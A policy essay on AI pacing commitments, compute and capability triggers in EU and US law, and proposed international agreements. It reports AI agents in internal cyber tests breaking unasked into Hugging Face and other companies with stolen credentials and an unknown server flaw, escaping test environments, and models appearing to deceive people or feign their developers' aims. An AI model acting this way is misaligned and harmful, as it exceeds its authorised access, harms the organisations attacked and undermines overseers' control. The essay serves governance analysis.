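Anthropic had given up the strictest part of its own policy six months earlier. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and introduced the current split between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances outsiders must review the report.

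Any remaining promise to hold back now depends on competitors. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which relies on Axios, quotes Anthropic as promising to delay dangerous AI "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A company that is level with its rivals therefore has no duty to wait. This makes sense if a lone pause would only give the lead to a less careful company. But Anthropic has to forecast how soon other companies will catch up to know whether its promise applies. The condition may seldom be met. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

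In explaining the change, Anthropic said the old policy had pushed it to build better classifiers, ASL-3 had proved manageable to implement, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But it acknowledged that reaching a threshold had mostly not persuaded governments and other companies to act, as it had hoped. It said the thresholds were too ambiguous for it to tell others that a model had definitely crossed one, and that political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

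Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the requirements of the higher levels on its own. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply with them, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to rewrite the policy before its models reached those levels.

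Critics can reply that a promise to pause matters most when a company cannot build the safeguards. The 2023 policy required a halt in that situation, whereas the response now may be a public report describing the gap. Uncertainty about whether a model needs the safeguards is not a decisive reason for the change either, since Anthropic applied ASL-3 without knowing whether Opus 4 needed it. But a false alarm does much more harm when the response is a halt, and a company that stopped every time it was unsure might stop for years. Defenders of the change add that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If they are right, outsiders had taken the policy for a firmer promise than it was.

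One very broad commitment remains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is an if-then commitment with no specific threshold for stopping. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

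### What actually stopped the work

In July 2026, during a test of their cyber abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

No capability threshold stopped the test. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved, so the agents ran on a model with a lower rating. A High rating mainly requires safeguards before release, and this test was internal. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately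 lowered.

The table lists the main slowdowns of 2026. Pretraining is the first large stage of training a model. Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model by rewarding it for success on tasks.

| When | What the company held back | Main stated or reported cause | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack; in one account also Astra's possible rating | Two weeks |
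| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two causes | Until 28 August |
| August | OpenAI: Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Possible Critical rating | Until each activity met the rules |
| August | Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | Further incidents | Until it had more safeguards |
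| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Higher security and alignment standards | At least six weeks |

The Critical threshold clearly caused the halt to Astra work that did not meet the new rules. Its role in OpenAI's other August slowdowns is less certain. On 18 August the company gave both the attack and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the attack. The attack was probably the main cause, because immediately after it, and well before the doubts about Astra, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

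The attack also showed where OpenAI's rules were too weak and led the company to add a new capability trigger. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol. Once it thought that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither category neatly. KTVU reports that OpenAI acted on safety concerns raised by its researchers and said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. The problem was therefore the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Astra's Critical rating probably still mattered, because OpenAI had said that a model with such abilities could cause serious harm even without a malicious user, and so had to meet a very high standard of alignment. OpenAI's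 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

Anthropic's actions were even less closely tied to thresholds. After its models broke into three organisations, the company tightened its test environments and, according to Fortune (2026), cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then argued for slowing the whole industry because AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, with AI helping to build AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

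In its August report, Anthropic said it had not reached its own threshold for accelerated research. Its chief executive called on the industry to slow down because research was accelerating, before the company accepted that it had reached the threshold. Either the threshold was too high or the company was too slow to apply it. The second is more likely, because METR later concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

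Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused Anthropic's November delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company raised the standards it must meet before training, moved more than 100 additional staff to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

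A company can slow down without an incident or a formal threshold, but outsiders cannot plan around such decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a similar complaint from OpenAI, which said that its training pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

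Outside evaluators could help with this, and both companies have promised them access. Zvi thinks the companies have not fully kept that promise, because they have trade secrets to protect and are not giving evaluators the full access that employees have.

Incidents did more than thresholds to build support for caution. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would create a consensus about risk, but KTVU reports that calls for more caution gained wider support after this year's incidents. But the next incident could be much worse than the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei concedes hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

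Companies can also be slow to notice or disclose an incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

### Promises nobody made in 2020

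Some people who favour if-then commitments want companies to apply them retroactively. They argue that a careful person writing such commitments in 2020 might have required a pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close. They say companies should therefore act as if they had made these promises, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. In their view, it matters little whether a model fully reached a milestone, because a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

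This helps counter the tendency to treat each milestone as harmless once a model has passed it. The usual reply is that the early thresholds were badly chosen. People often picked feats they assumed only a dangerous machine could manage, and then models passed difficult exams without becoming dangerous. Amodei also thinks an early pause would have achieved little. He compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

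The reply is convincing about exams but less so about deception or break-ins. An exam score was only an indirect sign of danger, while a model that attacks a company nobody told it to attack is already doing harm. Still, a list written now for 2020 is biased by hindsight, because its author can choose milestones that models have since reached.

Karnofsky's six candidates are a fairer test, because he published them in 2024. Astra's ability to find and exploit software flaws closely matches one of them. Anthropic may have reached a second, the acceleration of AI research. It is still unclear whether models give novices real help with weapons, and OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its framework. The list has held up reasonably well, at least for cyberattacks. But Karnofsky's example for weapons required safeguards that would reliably stop a determined user, and it is doubtful that Astra's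 safeguards against cyberattacks would meet that standard.

A company may still have good reasons to say that a threshold was badly chosen, but the objection is more credible if the company raises it before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic gave up its higher safety levels in February, before its models reached them. Its policy's changelog lists four more revisions between April and July. By the last of them, Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for novel weapons, this time after Opus 4.7 had arguably met it.

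## Should laws be triggered by a model's size, its capabilities or a date?

A company cannot reword a threshold set by law when a model comes close to it, as it can with its own. The law also binds the company's rivals, so no company has to slow down alone. But the law has to be much clearer than a company's framework, because a regulator may fine a company that guesses wrong about whether a duty applies.

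Those bound by a rule must be able to know beforehand whether it applies to them, a requirement lawyers call legal certainty. A good trigger should also match the danger, be hard to evade and stay accurate as the technology changes. The table gives rough judgements of three kinds of trigger on each criterion.

| Trigger | Legal certainty | Fit to risk | Ease of evasion | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
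| Size (training compute) | High, because developers budget compute before training | Moderate, since size only hints at ability | Moderate: stay just under the figure, or copy a larger model's abilities into a smaller one | Fast, as training methods improve |
| Capability | Low, because tests can miss an ability | High | Moderate: test badly, or not at all | Slow, mainly as defences improve |
| Date | High, unless legislators move the date | Low: harmless and dangerous systems get the same date | Easy if the law exempts products released earlier | Sudden, if the forecast behind the date fails |

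No trigger does well on all four counts, so legislators mix them.

### The EU's capability test and its size shortcut

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The legal test is based on capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the test as it stood on 27 July 2026 was whether a model has "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. But the article names no benchmark or passing score, so a developer could not tell from this wording alone whether its next model would qualify.

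*Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, helps a little by defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this standard is relative, a model released in 2030 with all of Astra's abilities might fall outside it if the best models had moved far ahead, even though it could still attack a hardened browser. The recital also states that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities only after its release.

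To make the test usable, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers can check this themselves, and early, because training a large model takes a lot of planning and they allocate the compute in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it is finished. A capability test cannot give that much warning, because there is nothing to test until training is well under way.

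The provider can contest the presumption by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge reports in *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but the relative standard may make the provider's task easier, because benchmarks can show fairly well that a model trails the most advanced ones.

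The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Size is still among the criteria, which are reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* and start with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. A provider that disagrees with its designation must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and needs new reasons.

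The Commission must amend the compute figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It can do this through a delegated act, which needs no new legislation, though Parliament and the member states can block it. Two years after the Act entered into force, the figure was still 10^25.

This design combines all three triggers. The legal test is capability, a model's size serves as evidence that a company can measure, and a regulator can correct misclassifications in either direction. The duties on general-purpose models also have a start date, August 2025. When capability tests are inconclusive, the presumption means that a developer above the size threshold still has the duties, while below it the Commission has to show that they should apply.

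### California and New York

The American state laws are simpler. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same threshold.

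| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Above 10^25, as a presumption | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Extra condition for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same as California |
| Can the developer contest it? | Yes, with evidence about capabilities | No | No |
| Can a smaller model be covered? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No | Not under the final definition |
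| Duties start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California's law closes some obvious loopholes. Its compute count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a developer cannot avoid the law by doing most of the work after the first training run. The law covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so duties can begin before training ends. Both states also cover models that a company uses only internally, as ML Strategies notes. This would have included the model behind the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, if it was large enough.

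A company can easily tell whether it meets the revenue condition, because it knows last year's revenue. DLA Piper notes that affiliates' revenue also counts, which stops a company from hiding a laboratory in a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Painter thought a company with fewer than 30 people could reach the frontier, and such a company might have almost no sales. California would still hold it to the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer, but would not require it to publish a safety framework. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that the New York law will reach only a handful of companies.

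New York gave up a better fit for more certainty. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That version defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute. It also covered some smaller models with abilities similar to a frontier model's if their compute had cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. This addressed distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one.

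Amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives a definition of a frontier model that refers only to compute. Companies operating in both states now have a single definition to follow, but the United States no longer has a provision aimed at small copies of powerful models.

The California State Assembly's *SB 1047* would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and a new state agency would have set the compute figure from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure but doesn't give an agency the power to change it. Instead, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI* (2025) explains,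 the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, though the legislature can ignore the advice.

Both laws may also face a federal challenge. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, expected the Trump administration to try to prevent a patchwork of state AI rules. Knowing exactly what triggers a law is of limited use to a company that doubts the law will survive.

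### A start date that nearly became a trigger

The best test of dates as triggers comes from another part of the EU AI Act, its rules for high-risk systems, which depend on what a system is for. They cover listed uses, such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and biometrics, and AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The technical standards that companies needed to tell them how to comply were late, and several member states were late in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules.

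The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) initially proposed replacing the fixed start dates for the high-risk duties with a trigger. Once the Commission formally decided that enough support was available, such as standards and guidelines, companies would have six months to comply for the listed uses and 12 months for products. If no decision came in time, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

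The trigger could only have brought the duties forward. A decision on 1 March 2027 would have started the duties for listed uses on 1 September, three months before the backstop. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their start date. Companies would have had at least six months' notice and would have known the latest possible date from the beginning.

That is fairly mild uncertainty, but legislators wouldn't accept it. The EU's data protection bodies asked whether a moveable deadline undermined legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Two parliamentary committees voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates to provide "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with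 fixed 2027 deadline* reports their argument that companies could not plan investment around a decision the Commission had yet to make. A parliamentary spokesperson told Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' news service, that Parliament and the member states had settled on fixed dates for the same reason.

As adopted, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) turned the two backstops into start dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Companies had expected the change, but any that had spent money to be ready by August did so more than a year earlier than necessary.

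A fixed date depends on a forecast, in this case of when the standards would be ready. The forecast behind August 2026 was wrong, and the one behind December 2027 could be too. Under the regulation, the Commission should have the support in place in good time, but the duties begin whether or not it does. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce rules that companies don't know how to follow, or move the date a second time. The Commission's trigger had the same problem because it had the same backstops, but it would have started the duties earlier if the standards were ready early.

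Dates are also easy to get around. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling that model without new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Releasing a product a month early can therefore exempt it for years. This matters less for frontier models, which companies replace every few months, than for long-lived medical devices.

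Fixed dates suit the high-risk rules reasonably well because hiring software already exists, and the only open question was when regulators and companies would be ready. But for abilities that no model has yet, a legislator who picks a date has to forecast when they will arrive.

In the Omnibus, legislators rejected a trigger with a guaranteed notice period and a known latest date, which is a warning for anyone who wants capability triggers in law. Capability triggers differ in one way, because a developer knows more about its own model than anyone else, whereas companies could only guess what the Commission would decide about standards.

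### How a compute figure ages

A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today could be matched in two years with 10^26 / 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25. That is far below the threshold in California and New York, and about five weeks later it would drop below the EU's threshold too.

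The next table shows the compute needed to match today's 10^26 model at different rates of improvement.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Fivefold | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 |

At a threefold annual efficiency gain, the compute needed for a given ability halves in about seven and a half months. A company willing to trail the frontier slightly can therefore wait and deliberately stay under the compute threshold.

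Training compute also doesn't reflect some of the ways models improve. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with the recent acceleration in capabilities, use much of their compute when they answer a question, and none of these laws counts that compute. Developers can also get more out of reinforcement learning without a larger first training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. California's law would count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but by that estimate GPT-5's total would still be smaller.

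Distillation is another gap. The Commission's guidelines partly close it by treating a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too. But this rule covers only the Act's basic category, which begins at around 10^23 FLOP. The Commission would have to designate the smaller model itself to class it as having systemic risk.

The threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them, ordinary models will eventually cross 10^25 FLOP while remaining far from the frontier. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. It should fall as algorithms improve if it marks a fixed level of danger, but rise with the size of the largest training runs if it marks the most advanced models, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities implies. Under Article 51, the Commission is to consider both algorithms and hardware, but the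 article doesn't specify which purpose the threshold serves, so a future amendment could raise or lower it.

A size trigger therefore doesn't require a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive, but it does require one of how quickly training will become more efficient. A legislature that sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and leaves it unchanged for five years is assuming that methods will barely improve. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could by then match a 10^26 model with about 4 × 10^23 operations. This forecast is easier to correct than a timeline, because researchers can measure each year how much compute it takes to reach an old benchmark score, but someone must have the power to change the threshold.

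### Can a capability be a legal trigger?

A capability trigger would avoid most of this. If the law applied to any model that could talk an amateur through making a biological weapon, it would cover a 10^26-operation model with that ability in 2027 and a 10^24-operation model with it in 2032. It would also exempt a very large model that was harmless. Legislators with very different timelines could vote for it, for the same reason that people with different timelines can support a company's if-then commitment.

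One objection to capability triggers is that their wording is too vague for a law with penalties. A company framework can use phrases like "significantly help" or "meaningful help" because the company decides what they mean. In court, either side could have argued a decent case about whether Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had met the company's threshold for novel weapons. Hochul complained that even a law whose main trigger was a number was not specific enough.

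Another problem with capability triggers is that the evidence comes from the developer. Tests are better at finding an ability than at ruling it out, and the people who run them usually work for the company whose product is at stake. California's statute mostly leaves this unchanged. Its compute and revenue thresholds determine which companies must publish a framework, in which each company describes how it sets its own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The text in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025) names the kinds of behaviour that make a risk catastrophic, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control. But it sets no test or score for deciding when a model has reached that point. The law is therefore triggered by size, while each company still defines its own capability trigger. A company can be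 held to the framework it has published, but it can also publish a new one.

 

A duty that depends on test results also gives developers a reason not to test. Suppose a test costs $1 million, the model has a 10% chance of having the capability, and the safeguards required for that capability cost $50 million. A developer who tests pays $6 million on average. Suppose also that if an untested model has the capability, the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering it later, and the developer must then pay for the safeguards plus a fine. Skipping the test is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $70 million. If the regulator were certain to discover the capability, any fine above $10 million would make testing cheaper.

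Current penalties are far below that. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's cap is $1 million per violation. Developers also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, so they have more incentive to test than the fines alone provide.

The simplest fix is to use size to decide who must test and the test results to decide who must add expensive safeguards. Size is adequate for the first decision because testing is cheap relative to a training run and a needless test does little harm. A legislature could also presume that an untested model above the size threshold has the relevant capability, which would remove most of the incentive to avoid testing.

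A size threshold will miss small models, so they need a different trigger. The EU lets a regulator designate models, which fits the danger better than any fixed number, but a developer may not know beforehand that its model will qualify. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its criteria and giving notice before the duties begin.

A safe harbour restores some certainty for developers. The law would list the tests to run and how much effort to put into them, and a developer that did all this and found nothing would face no penalty if the capability turned up later. EU product law already works in a similar way, since a company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply. But the Omnibus shows what happens when the standards are late, and tests of frontier models go out of date much faster than standards for medical devices. A safe harbour for AI would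 need an expiry date, perhaps as short as a year, and should end at once if the developer learns of evidence that its tests missed something.

Review clauses can keep compute thresholds up to date, but how quickly they work matters as much as whether they exist. California's yearly advice has no effect until a new law is passed. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, even with a pressing deadline. If a legislature reviewed its threshold once a year and then took eight months to change it, the threshold could lag behind better methods by up to 20 months. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would fall about sixfold in that time, so the legislature would have to set the threshold at roughly a sixth of the level that worried it.

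## Can rivals agree now to act at a threshold reached later?

A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, and a national law does not bind companies in other countries. A conditional agreement is meant to solve both problems. It is an if-then commitment in which several states or companies promise now that they will all stop or slow down once AI reaches a stated level. Until then, they carry on much as before. Each party has to trust the others to keep the promise.

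### Why sign a promise that may never apply?

One attraction, as with a company's if-then commitment, is that sceptics expect to lose little by signing. Suppose a country would lose 100 units by stopping. A government that sees a 5% chance of AI reaching the threshold expects to lose 5, while one that sees a 60% chance expects to lose 60 but also expects the agreement to prevent a disaster.

But the sceptical government has agreed to a stop it does not expect to make. If AI reaches the threshold, stopping will cost 100, not 5, and the government will have a strong reason to argue that the threshold was badly chosen. Sceptics also have little reason to pay in advance for inspectors or chip monitoring.

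The other attraction is that states may agree more easily before they know who will lead. Suppose that winning a race to transformative AI is worth +10 to a state and losing it −10, and that the risk of disaster from racing lowers each side's expected payoff by 4. If p is a state's chance of winning, racing is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) − 4, or 20p − 14. If an agreement that everyone kept were worth 0, a state would gain by signing whenever its chance of winning was below 70%. Two evenly matched states would both sign, but a state with a 90% chance would refuse because racing is worth 4 to it.

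Such an agreement works only if states are unsure who will win and admit it. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, neither will sign, even though they cannot both be right. The argument requires a forecast of who will build transformative AI, but not of when it will arrive. Forethought roughly estimates that the United States is more likely to lead in 2027 and 2035, and that the two countries are about even only by 2045. States would therefore find it easiest to agree on a threshold they expect to be far off, but they would also have the least reason to hurry.

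Reactions to Amodei's call for a slowdown suggest that governments already have firm ideas about who is ahead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. These public statements may not match what either government would accept in private.

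### What each proposal would trigger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, outlined a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would set that threshold. Current models and systems built for a single task would be unaffected. A company could still develop a more general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a level the outline takes from nuclear reactors.

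Under the outline, states would verify one another's compliance out of self-interest, but it includes no method for doing so. In 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten published a fuller version in which developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management, and a network of safety institutes could order a pause.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common limits measured mainly by perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he wrote for OpenAI in November 2026, describes perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, with lower values being better. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. On its main test set, this fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce important results in mathematics. If these are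 natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece a typical probability of about 37%, and the later model about 47%.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits would follow. He proposes no number for the first limit, but he expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public reply from other laboratories as of 23 November.

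Unlike a limit on training compute, a perplexity limit takes account of better training methods as well as bigger runs. But it misses whatever developers add after the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, although reasoning made the later model far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

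In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards together in the meantime, because passing laws takes time. His November essay is mostly about those laws. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. He gives no values for the thresholds, which an agency would set. Regulators could block a model that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

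Amodei's more specific idea is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later models, except for safety work. The rule would apply to every large advance, so no one would need to estimate where danger begins. Setting the length of the wait would still require a judgment about how fast models succeed one another.

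In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group whose model had recently underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. But it is hard to see how a rule of this length could delay either milestone by years.

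The AI Futures Project has its own plans. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer the American government four options, in rough order of difficulty:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. This would leave at most 5% for everything else, including unpublished research on new capabilities.
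- A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if they finished training it some months ago, perhaps nine.
- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate.

For the last option, Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1% existential risk a month. That is about 11% over a year, more than 5,000 times the 0.002% in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Both figures are illustrations, but two states that agreed to "stop when the risk is too high" could have limits this far apart in mind.

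| Proposal | What triggers the duty | The duty | Who checks | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes judge that loss of control is too close | Halt potentially unsafe training | Safety institutes; states check one another | Proof that the risk is very low |
| Pachocki's common limits | An agreed perplexity, not yet set | Do not train past it | Undecided; laboratories must first make their scores comparable | An agreed milestone in monitoring |
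| Amodei's thresholds | A capability level set by an agency | No training or deployment without better safety | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Matching safety improvements |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | No use in improving later models | As above | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| AI Futures Project, second and third options | A government decision to start | Minimum shares of computing power, or only older models in research | Auditors inside the companies | Government revises the figures, or the model is old enough |

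### Agreements that would start at once

Others think it would be a mistake to wait for a threshold. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement whose restrictions would apply as soon as it took effect. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what companies used them for, and governments would outlaw research that led towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. People would keep access to current AI applications. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a deal, and that better training methods could weaken it.

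Lifland also wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown at home would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate or steal from.

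Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in Congress to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill does not promise that development will resume once safety improves.

Starting a pause immediately removes the argument about whether AI has reached a threshold, since inspectors can count chips today. But an early pause may do harm if dangerous systems are decades away, and sceptics would give up more by signing than they would under a conditional agreement. Rivals would therefore be back to disagreeing about timelines, which such agreements were supposed to prevent.

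Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, illustrates the case for acting now with a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Slowing from 90 km/h to 50 does not make this safe, so the driver should stop. Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85. The analogy will not persuade someone who doubts that there is a canyon nearby, but economists have tested how groups behave when they know that a catastrophic threshold exists and do not know where it is.

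### Experiments with a hidden threshold

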